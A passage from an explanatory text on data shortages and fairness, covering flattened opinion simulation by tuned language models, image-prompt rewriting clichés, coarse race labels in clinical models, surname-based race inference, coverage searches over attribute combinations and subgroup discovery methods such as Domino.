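Models do much better on totals. Chen and colleagues also asked models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer, rather than give one person's answer. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the models' overall totals for the US survey differed from the real ones by 0.011 to 0.023 when they estimated percentages, and by 0.056 to 0.090 when they answered as individuals.

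It is less clear whether flattening itself has shrunk from one model generation to the next. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) divided the standard deviation of models' answers by that of people's answers, so a score of 1 means equal spread. GPT-4o scored 0.58 and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 0.65, a difference well within the margin of error. Dialect bias also persists. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that models correct the dialect without saying so, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model compares texts directly. None of these studies repeated Wang and colleagues' test of outsider imitation, so they don't show whether newer models still fail it. They also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

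### What tuning adds to the shortage

After a model has learned from web text, developers tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Ziaei separated the effects of these stages by testing one family of models at each step, from the untuned Llama 3.1 70B to the finished Tulu 3. The test used 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from 12 countries. For each respondent, the model had to predict the answer from a description of about 60 words.

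| Stage of training | Accuracy | Spread, 5 Western countries | Spread, 7 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| + example instructions and answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| + preferred and rejected answers | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| + tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned model + survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Before tuning, the model's answers varied somewhat more than people's, and by the same amount for both sets of countries. The first stage of tuning removed about half the overall spread, created a gap between the two sets and barely improved accuracy. Further training on real survey answers made the model more accurate but widened the gap. In Nigeria the spread fell to 0.11, compared with 0.73 in the United States.

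A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this. The final model predicted 60.9% of Nigerian answers correctly and 53.1% of American ones, so Nigeria would seem better served. One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The model and GPT-4o both predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. This misrepresents what Kenyans said, even if one may well prefer a chatbot that gives 1 as its own answer.

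These results show that tuning causes flattening, but they do not rule out the web text as another cause. Always choosing each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than the untuned model was, so some of that model's wide spread was probably noise. It may have learned little about Nigerians and varied its answers anyway, until tuning replaced the noise with a single guess. Ziaei suspects that the countries that lost the most spread are also the scarcest in the web text, but did not measure this. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, showed almost no gap between the two sets of countries, so the starting model matters as well as the tuning.

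The people who rate answers could be another source of harm. In preference tuning, raters choose the better of two answers and developers train the model towards the winners. If nine raters in ten belong to one group, the tenth rater's preferences have little influence. Ziaei cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models tuned on human feedback leaned left compared with US demographic groups and poorly reflected the views of people aged 65 and over. Unrepresentative raters could explain this, but so could the web text or developers' instructions to the raters. In Tulu 3, preference tuning restored a little of the variety that the answers had lost, so it did not cause that loss. However, Ziaei did not vary who did the rating, and raters can change which opinion a model favours without changing how much its answers vary.

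Hiring a few raters from each group would not settle whether a model portrays that group well, because raters from the same group can disagree. The three native speakers who checked C4 for Deas and colleagues agreed fairly well on whether a text sounded native, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less on whether a model should produce such text (0.19), and no better than chance on whether the text reinforced stereotypes (−0.02).

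### Portrayals by image generators

Image generators can exaggerate imbalances in their data in the same way that a 70–30 split became 100–0 in the survey example. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a review of the field, uses "amplification bias" for a shift away from the proportions in the training data and "censorship bias" for cases where safety filters suppress content about particular identities.

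Balestri's results suggest that imbalances on the web are not the only influence on generated pictures. Software classified 94% of the people in Gemini's pictures as women and 71% of those in GPT Image's as men. A general shortage of one sex in web photographs could not produce both results. GPT Image's output also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 99% men for "a human being" to 27.5% for "someone". Neither company's training data is public, so Balestri could not trace the cause. The audit's racial categories also call for some caution because software assigned them. It labelled nearly all the people in both sets of pictures white, although Gemini's had noticeably darker skin on average than GPT Image's.

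Urman and colleagues traced one cause. In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it, and users usually cannot turn this off. The researchers wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and submitted each one without a country and then in 31 combinations of language and place, covering 15 languages. They collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5.

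Rewritten prompts set in the United States stayed closest to those that named no country. For Finland, the rewriting added "snow", "pine" and "birch", even to prompts about advertising or politics, and for Egypt it added pyramids and pharaohs. In the Swiss and Nordic settings, 77–96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words, so flattening isn't confined to poor countries or those with little presence online.

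Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting changed the pictures by giving original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriting step. The rewritten prompts produced more uniform pictures within each country, raising flattening scores from 0.75 to 0.86 in one model and from 0.85 to 0.98 in the other. Kangaroos became a distinctive feature of Australian pictures only after rewriting. India was a partial exception, since the image models produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too. The main experiment covered only four English-speaking settings, and a smaller follow-up covered Switzerland.

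If a rewriting model adds kangaroos to the prompt, training the image model on more photographs of ordinary Australian streets would do little to remove them. The clichés may still begin with a data shortage, but the developer would have to look for it in the text that the rewriting model learned from.

### Whether better prompts repair the portrayal

A model told only that someone is Nigerian can hardly do better than guess a typical Nigerian answer, but Ziaei's descriptions also gave age, sex, religion, trust in others, involvement in community life and a position on two broad scales of cultural values. Ziaei estimated that even the best single guess from such a description would preserve about 31% of the variation in people's answers on average. The survey-trained model preserved 11% for Nigeria, so it failed to reflect differences that the descriptions contained.

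In Wang and colleagues' study, prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" often brought the responses closer to those of group members, probably because web text gives its authors' names more often than their race. The improvement was smaller for White people's names, and the method can't be used for traits that names don't signal, such as impaired vision.

Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, did not make answers as varied as people's. GPT-4 became incoherent before it reached that level. In Ziaei's test, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the survey-trained Tulu model's answers and increased the spread from 0.50 to 0.51. The model had not kept a hidden range of opinions that sampling could bring out. Sending 5% of the questions to a model without survey training raised Nigeria's spread from 0.13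 to 0.36 on held-out data, still far below the human level.

Asking for percentages works better, as the US totals showed. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state a distribution for the question about wife-beating and then drew answers from it, the answers varied again. Accuracy fell by 12 points, but some loss is unavoidable because matching a split in opinion means sometimes choosing an answer other than the most likely one. Yet in Chen and colleagues' tests, the models exaggerated group differences even when they gave percentages. A good total for the whole country is therefore no evidence that the figures for a small group are right. Developers who used such answers as synthetic training examples would pass on the exaggeration.

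The most successful correction that Ziaei cites replaced short descriptions of people with transcripts of two-hour interviews. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that models given these transcripts predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The method requires finding and interviewing every person the model will imitate, which Ziaei considers too expensive for most international surveys.

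## Choosing the attributes that define subgroups

The attributes in a dataset can leave out much of what makes a model fail, just as Ziaei's short descriptions left out much of what made people answer differently. Developers usually divide people by age, sex and race because their records contain those attributes. But a category may be too broad, or it may only be correlated with the real cause of the errors. Sometimes nobody recorded the attribute that matters, and some problems appear only when someone looks at two attributes together.

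### Broad categories

US health records often list both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, tested whether models also perform differently across the groups within such categories. They used data from 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital, where patients could choose a specific entry such as "Asian - Chinese". These entries gave 26 narrow groups within four broad ones (White, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian).

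The researchers trained models to predict whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within 72 hours. They judged each model by four measures, which made 12 comparisons. In each, they calculated how much performance varied among the four broad groups and how much it varied, on average, among the narrow groups within a broad one. Performance varied more among the narrow groups in 9 of the 12 comparisons, sometimes more than twice as much. Small groups give noisier results, which could have inflated the variation among the narrow groups, so the researchers shrank the broad groups to about the size of the narrow ones, repeated the comparisons and found the same pattern.

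The "White" category, for example, included Brazilian patients. The hospital admitted them less often than White patients as a whole, and the models underestimated their risk and missed more of those who needed admission. An audit that compared only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients would not have found these differences.

A shortage of records explained little of the variation. None of the four measures correlated significantly with group size for admission or critical illness. But the narrow groups differed in how often each outcome occurred, which illnesses they had, and what the same entry in the record implied. For example, nurses score each arriving patient's urgency from 1 to 5, and in three of the four broad groups, the risk of death or intensive care at a given score differed between narrow groups. More records of Brazilian patients might not fix this, because the models'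 inputs did not include the patient's group.

These results come from one hospital, and a list of groups that suits Boston, with its Cape Verdean and Brazilian residents, may not suit another city. The records also held only the broad category, with no narrower one, for 92% of visits by White patients and 83% of visits by Black patients.

Training a model with the most detailed labels available can backfire. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tried three ways of labelling people whom US statistics have often grouped as "Asian Pacific Islander". The first used one label for the whole group, the second used two (Asian, and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander), and the third used more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. They used Californian census data to train a standard neural network and five methods designed to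 treat groups more equally. The models predicted either income or whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes.

The researchers tested every model on the finest groups, whichever labels it had trained with, and recorded the largest gap in sensitivity between any two groups. The finest training labels did not always give the smallest gap. For journey times, the smallest gap, 0.03, came from a method that had trained with two labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may learn accidental patterns when groups are very small, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing a label.

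They advise choosing the training labels by experiment but testing on the finest groups available, with error bars for the small ones. This seems right, because coarse groups may help a model learn but can only hide its failures in testing. They make an exception for methods that leave the model unchanged and afterwards adjust one or two numbers for each group, such as the cut-off. With so little to estimate, those methods are less likely to go wrong when the labels are fine.

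### Attributes that stand in for something else

On the 2000 US census, 97% of those who chose "Other" as their race also identified as Hispanic, so the label mostly marked one group rather than a mix of people with little in common. Wang and colleagues compared keeping "Other" as a group, moving each person in it to the race of the most similar person in the data, and leaving these people out of training. Keeping the group often gave the most accurate predictions of employment for its members. For income, no option was consistently best, and two of the methods did better when the researchers moved people to other groups. Knowing the history of a category was therefore useful but did not determine how to treat it.

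In medical imaging, an attribute can accompany the cause of a performance gap without being the cause. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) warns that differences in how well a model performs on chest X-rays of men and women often come from something else, such as tubes and lines visible in the image. A developer who saw only the difference between the sexes might collect more X-rays of women when the model needed more X-rays with tubes.

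Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 images. Its sensitivity was 0.48 for men and 0.46 for women, so a check by sex alone would show little difference. But its sensitivity was 0.59 for X-rays taken from back to front and 0.46 for those taken from front to back, which magnify the heart's outline. The direction of the X-ray may partly be a proxy for illness severity, since hospitals often take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand.

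The amount of detail people give can also be informative. In the Boston data, Black patients who named a more specific origin, such as Cape Verdean, had fewer recorded illnesses than those who chose only "Black". Movva and colleagues suggest that the first group includes more immigrants, who tend to be healthier than people born in the United States. If so, the entry partly reflects where someone was born.

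### What a race label measures

Race labels in different datasets may not measure the same thing. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race is a product of history and social relations with several dimensions, and that a researcher should choose the dimension that fits the outcome under study. They adapt a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth:

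| Dimension | How researchers measure it | Examples of outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity: how people describe themselves | Open question | Voting, attitudes, social networks |
| Self-classification: the box people tick | Question with fixed options | Illness rates, population change |
| Observed race: what others take someone to be | An interviewer's judgment | Discrimination, policing, provision of health care |
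| Reflected race: what people believe others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype: physical appearance | Skin colour, hair texture, eye shape | Discrimination, differences in income |

One person can have different answers in different rows. Someone may tick "Hispanic" on a form while a police officer writes "White", and the officer's impression is the better measure for a study of police stops. A single project may also need two measures. In the Boston hospital, self-classification suits a comparison of illness rates, but observed race would be better for detecting whether nurses judged urgency differently according to how patients looked to them.

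Hanna and colleagues point out that a famous dispute about algorithmic fairness relies on race labels of unknown origin. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared how COMPAS, the reoffending tool mentioned earlier, scored Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. The county supplied the labels, and one of the reporters later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how officials had assigned them. Police elsewhere may record race based on what people report, state records or an officer's judgment, and a person's recorded race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

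Datasets that are combined may not record race in the same way. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses a national drug survey, in which people reported their own race, and a database of court records called Neulaw. It is unclear whether the race entries in Neulaw came from the defendants, and the database's creator estimated who was of Hispanic descent. If the two sources classify the same people differently, comparing them can show a false disparity or hide a real one.

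Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes proposed instead letting an algorithm group people by the disadvantage under study, such as living in a segregated area, to avoid reinforcing racial categories. Hanna and colleagues object that people would still interpret the new groups as races, and that groups built from housing patterns might be of little use in studying courts or schools. They also argue that existing racial categories affect how people are treated, so a study can't measure that treatment without them.

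### Face datasets that disagree

Most face datasets record observed race, because an annotator looks at each photograph and picks a category. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, examined four datasets that use equivalent categories: Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset's labels, as a model of how its annotators assign race, and then had all four classifiers label the same faces.

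A classifier trained on one of the datasets, BFW, matched the labels on 90% of held-out BFW faces but on only 64% of the faces in another, FairFace. To test whether the classifiers disagreed only because they had trained on different kinds of faces, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. For three of the four datasets, the three classifiers from the same dataset agreed with one another more than the original four did, although each had trained on a third as many faces. They conclude that the datasets differ mainly in their rules for assigning race.

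They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. High agreement may seem reassuring, but Khan and Fu suspect that it reflects a narrow range of faces. They collected photographs of two ethnic groups from each category's home region and found large differences within every region:

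| Region | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and South-East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the figures are rough. The pattern still matters when counting examples, because a dataset could be one-quarter Black by its own labels and contain hardly any faces like those of Ethiopians, a gap the labels would not show. *Gender Shades* avoided part of this problem by using skin type, which annotators can judge without deciding what race somebody is. But skin type leaves out other features that may affect a face classifier, such as eye shape.

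### Attributes that nobody recorded

Often there are no demographic labels at all. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, read the public summaries of 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by 2023. Only 25 summaries (3.6%) gave the race or ethnicity of the people the device was tested on or intended for. Six (0.9%) gave any socioeconomic information, and fewer than one in five gave ages.

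Reporting has improved since then. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the summaries of 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (15.5%) included race or ethnicity, and 43.5% included sex. These figures cover only what companies published, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* acknowledges that a summary may leave out information the company gave the regulator. But a hospital choosing a device sees only the summary, and usually can't tell whether the company tested the device on patients like the hospital's own.

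The gap also exists outside the United States and for attributes other than race. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no approved product it examined in Japan had performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products, 15% of the total, had figures for different makes of scanner. Such details are worth recording, since one system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines. Research papers often omit demographic details too. According to *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, 58.6% of the studies it covered, from 2020 to 2023, reported sex or gender and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

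Some attributes are missing from datasets because people can't safely disclose them. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality has good reason to lie on a form, and so does someone without legal residence. Asking about a sensitive attribute can even worsen a shortage of data. Hanna and colleagues cite the attempt to add a citizenship question to the US census, which raised fears that fewer Latino people would take part.

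Concealment also makes the remaining records misleading. Suppose 4% of a population belongs to a persecuted minority and half of its members hide this. The group will appear to be 2% of the population, and an audit will measure the model's performance only on members who felt safe enough to disclose their membership. They may be richer or live in more tolerant cities than those who hid it. Developers should at least record "no" separately from "did not answer", although this doesn't help with people who felt they had to answer "no".

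### Inferring race from surname and address

When records lack race, because of the law, privacy or the sensitivity of the question, US researchers often estimate it from names and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which lenders' regulators and health researchers both use. It multiplies two numbers for each racial group, the frequency of the surname in that group and the group's share of the neighbourhood:

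probability of group, given surname and place ∝ frequency of surname in group × group's share of place

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to 1. For example, a neighbourhood might be 20% Black and 80% White, and 6 in every 10,000 Black people and 2 in every 10,000 White people might have a particular surname. The products are 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so a resident with that surname has a 1.2 / 2.8, or 43%, chance of being Black.

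This calculation assumes that a surname is equally common among a group's members wherever they live. That may not hold if, for instance, Hispanic residents are mostly of Mexican origin in one county and mostly of Cuban origin in another. The US Census Bureau publishes surname frequencies only for names that appear at least 100 times, and only for a few broad racial categories. For people with rarer names, the method can use only their neighbourhood.

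Researchers introduce further errors when they replace each person's probabilities with the single most likely group. In the example, they would count everyone as White, although 43% are Black. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) measured the effect using Florida's voter file, which includes voters' self-reported race. Assigning each voter to the most likely group overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

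Assigning each person to one group also makes differences between groups look smaller. Chasalow and colleagues prove that, for two groups in one place, the measured gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the share of people assigned to the first group who belong to the second, plus the share assigned to the second who belong to the first. If these shares are 10% and 20%, a model that is 10 percentage points less accurate for one group will appear to be only 7 points less accurate. The proof assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, names are unrelated to the outcome. That would not hold for a speech recogniser that makes more errors on unfamiliar names.

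The same paper extends the method to finer groups, for which nobody has published surname frequencies. Researchers start with a list of typical names for each group, which experts or a language model can supply. A model converts names to embeddings and sorts similar names into clusters. The embeddings place "Fernandez" close to "Hernandez" even if only one is on a list. The lists alone are not reliable enough. "Lee" was on the list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black.

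The method corrects for this by comparing places. Suppose a group makes up 10% of one town and 50% of another, and 7% of people in the first town and 31% in the second have a name from a particular cluster. If the cluster is equally common among the group's members in both towns, and equally common among everyone else in both towns, then 61% of the group's members and 1% of other people must have such a name. These frequencies replace the missing surname table.

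Chasalow and colleagues tested their method on the 1900 US census, which counted Chinese and Japanese people separately, and on Lebanon's voter registry, which lists religious sects. They report accurate probabilities in both datasets, and results close to those of BISG where the usual tables exist. The method needs stricter conditions when nobody knows how many members of a fine-grained group live in each place. No member of one group can have a name on another group's list, which would be hard to ensure for, say, English and Irish people.

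Estimates for individuals can be poor even when the group totals are accurate. In one Florida test with 500 clusters, the average precision for Asian voters was 0.25, where 1 would mean every Asian voter ranked above everyone else. With 100 clusters in Lebanon, it was 0.69 for Armenian Orthodox voters, probably because Armenian surnames are distinctive. The method therefore suits estimating how a model treats a group, but not making decisions about a particular person. It also requires names and addresses, which hospitals usually remove from X-rays and records before sharing them. If people hid their religion to stay safe, inferring it from their names could put them in danger.

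### Patterns that appear only in combinations

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a badly served subgroup, even when each attribute is recorded accurately. For example, a model could be 70% accurate for Black women and White men, and 90% accurate for Black men and White women. If the four groups are the same size, the model is 80% accurate for women, men, Black people and White people, so separate checks by sex and by race would show no gap.

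The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" when she showed that laws against race discrimination and laws against sex discrimination could both fail to capture what Black women experienced. Fairness researchers were slow to take up the idea. Wang and colleagues looked at 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than two groups, and only seven of those papers reported results for more than one attribute.

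A combination may be scarce without needing many examples of its own, because a model may learn what it needs from people who share one of the attributes. Wang and colleagues tested this for Black women, the smallest of four groups in their census data. They trained models on one group at a time, with the same number of examples each time, and measured AUROC on Black women:

| Prediction | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
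|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Public health insurance | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Long journey to work | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Who was in the training data made little difference for income, but for journeys to work, a model trained on White men did much worse than one trained on Black women.

The researchers then trained models on the best mixture of Black men and White women, and replaced some of them with Black women while keeping the total the same. This hardly improved predictions of health insurance, so data from the two related groups was already nearly sufficient. It did improve predictions of journey times, which suggests a pattern specific to Black women. The results are somewhat noisy, with margins of 0.01 to 0.02 on the figures in the table, but a developer can run the same test before paying for new data if there are enough members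 of the small group to test on.

### Searching for uncovered combinations

Nobody could run that test on every combination. Ten attributes with five values each produce 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A dataset of a million people would leave at least 89% of them empty, and collecting 30 examples of each would require about 293 million people. A subgroup can also be defined by only some of the attributes, such as "women over 60" in a dataset that also records income. Including these subgroups gives each attribute a sixth option, "any", and raises the total to 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

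Asudeh and colleagues reduce this to a shorter list by looking for the broadest descriptions that fall below a coverage threshold. Their search relies on the fact that adding a condition to a description never increases the number of people who fit it. If a dataset has too few older people with darker skin, it must also have too few older women with darker skin, so the women don't need a separate entry. They call a description a maximal uncovered pattern if too few examples fit it but enough would fit if any one of its conditions were removed.

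Suppose a dataset for diagnosing skin disease has 1,000 patients and the threshold is 30. The figures are invented:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 60 | 310 | 22 |
| Women 60 and over | 140 | 12 |
| Men under 60 | 301 | 60 |
| Men 60 and over | 140 | 15 |

The search starts with the broadest descriptions and adds one condition at a time:

| Conditions | Descriptions to check | Smallest count | New entries on the list |
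|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Darker skin: 109 | None |
| 2 | 12 | 60 and over, darker skin: 27 | 60 and over, darker skin |
| 3 | 6 (2 skipped) | Women under 60, darker skin: 22 | Women under 60, darker skin |

In the last round, the search skips older women with darker skin and older men with darker skin, because both fall within a group already on the list. It adds younger women with darker skin because every broader group that includes them has enough people: 332 women under 60, 34 women with darker skin and 82 people under 60 with darker skin. The final list has two groups. Checking only the full combinations would have produced three, without showing that two of them were parts of one larger gap.

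Fixing a broad gap can reveal narrower ones. Three more older patients with darker skin would bring that group to 30, but the women and men in it would each still number fewer than 30, so both would then appear on the list. Developers therefore have to decide how many combined conditions they want to cover. Asudeh and colleagues describe a dataset by the largest number of conditions at which every relevant description has enough examples. In this example that number is one, because every single attribute has enough examples but one of the pairs does not.

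Even this shorter list can become unmanageable. Asudeh and colleagues construct a dataset in which each record has a "yes" for a different attribute and a "no" for all the others. With 20 records, 20 attributes and a threshold of 11, it has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns. They use this construction to prove that no algorithm can always list all such patterns quickly, although real datasets usually have far fewer.

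Someone who knows the subject still has to choose the attributes and remove combinations that hardly anyone fits, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. They also have to set the boundaries for attributes such as age. A boundary at 60 groups a patient of 61 with one of 95, much as "Asian" groups Korean patients with Indian ones. The search can't find a shortage that involves an attribute the data doesn't record. In the chest X-ray study, pacemakers helped define one of the groups on which the model did worst, but only 200 of the test images had pacemaker annotations. Bissoto and colleagues found that group with an algorithm that doesn't need recorded attributes.

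## Finding subgroups that nobody labelled

The algorithm that found the pacemaker group is an example of subgroup discovery, which searches a model's errors and embeddings for subgroups on which the model behaves differently, even though no recorded attribute identifies them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called the problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in density and position, and a model may detect the common kinds well and the rare kinds badly. Its average score won't show this if the test set labels them all "lung cancer".

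Their main example is a model that detects collapsed lungs, trained on the same 112,120 chest X-rays that Larrazabal and colleagues used to study sex ratios. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapse can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

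The dataset had no label for drains. A radiologist found the pattern by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases lacked a drain. This kind of review depends on what the reviewer notices, and it can easily miss a rare subtype. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing subtypes in advance and labelling the test images by subtype. With these labels, they found that a model for detecting hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures. But a list can only include subtypes that somebody thought of, and labelling them takes a lot of a specialist's time.

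They therefore tested whether an algorithm could help find such subgroups. They used k-means, which groups cases with similar embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. A clinician comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of spotting the difference.

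The same method failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The model's AUROC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, but the clusters did not separate the two groups. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one.

### How the search works

Most later methods follow roughly the same steps:

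1. Take cases that the model did not train on. For each one, record an embedding, the correct label and the model's prediction.
2. Cluster the cases so that those in the same cluster have similar embeddings and, in some methods, similar labels and predictions.
3. Measure the model's performance in each cluster and compare it with performance on all the other cases.
4. Work out what the cases in a badly served cluster have in common, by looking at them, checking the metadata or having software suggest a description.
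5. Confirm on new cases that the model does worse on that kind of case.

GEORGE, the method from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters the embeddings of the model under test separately for each class. For example, it might split the collapsed lungs into several clusters, then do the same for the healthy lungs. Developers can then retrain the model with the clusters as its groups. Standard clustering often missed small groups on which the model did badly, but asking for too many clusters produced spurious ones.

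Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, took embeddings from a separate model instead, such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Their method, also called Domino, uses labels and predictions in the clustering itself. It scores how well a case belongs in a cluster by multiplying four numbers:

score = cluster's share of the data × fit of the embedding × (share of the cluster with the same label)ʷ × (share with the same prediction)ʷ

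The developer chooses the weight w. Suppose two clusters are the same size, and the embedding of one X-ray fits cluster 1 twice as well as cluster 2. The patient is ill, but the model predicted "healthy". In cluster 1, half the patients are ill and half the predictions are "healthy". In cluster 2, 90% of the patients are ill and 90% of the predictions are "healthy". If w is 0, only the embedding counts, so cluster 1 scores 2, cluster 2 scores 1, and the X-ray joins cluster 1. If w is 1, cluster 1 scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and cluster 2 scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the X-ray joins the other missed cases in cluster 2.

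Domino can also suggest descriptions of clusters, because CLIP embeds images and phrases in the same space. It averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the result. If a bird detector wrongly reports birds in images of empty skies, a useful description would be "sky".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 trials using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each trial, a model did badly on a group that the researchers knew about but hid from Domino. Domino identified the group in 36% of trials, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When the hidden group was a rare kind of photograph, Domino's first suggestion was the group's name or a synonym 34.7% of the time. Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, so a search that finds nothing is weak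 evidence that a model performs well on every group. The method is still a standard point of comparison, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) tests a newer one against both Domino and GEORGE.

In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, embeddings from outside models beat those of the model under test by nearly 15 percentage points. The score was the share of the ten images most typical of a cluster that belonged to the hidden group. The gap was much smaller when the model under test had learned a shortcut, probably because a model that relies on chest drains has to represent them internally. A model that trained on very few examples of a group may not represent what makes the group distinctive, so its own embeddings are poorly suited to finding the effects of a data shortage.

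### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

The subgroups in *Domino*'s trials were known in advance, but a hospital does not know which ones to look for. Bissoto and colleagues tested a simplified version of Domino in that situation, using 223,228 chest X-rays and the model for enlarged hearts described earlier. Their version clusters images by CLIP embeddings and the model's predictions, without using the correct labels, so a hospital could use it on patients with unconfirmed diagnoses. They formed 15 clusters from 22,263 images and assigned the 22,281 test images to them.

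Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered subgroups. Across 17 subgroups based on recorded attributes, such as age, sex, race and other diseases, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These figures come from the paper's tables, while its abstract gives slightly lower upper ends, 0.90 and 0.94. The table below shows six of the discovered subgroups:

| Subgroup | What its images tend to share | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
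|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5 | High scores from the model | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Pacemakers, back-to-front view, high scores | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, support devices, high scores | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A6 | Unknown | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
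| A7 | Back-to-front view, otherwise unknown | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The difference between the two accuracy ranges is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy depends on how common the disease is:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The prevalence of enlarged hearts ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered subgroups, but only from 10% to 24% across the recorded ones. If the model had its average sensitivity of 0.47 and specificity of 0.94 in every subgroup, its accuracy would be 0.90 where prevalence is 8% and 0.65 where it is 61%. That difference covers most of the range in accuracy that Bissoto and colleagues observed across the discovered subgroups. Across the recorded subgroups, differences in prevalence alone would make accuracy vary only from 0.83 to 0.89.

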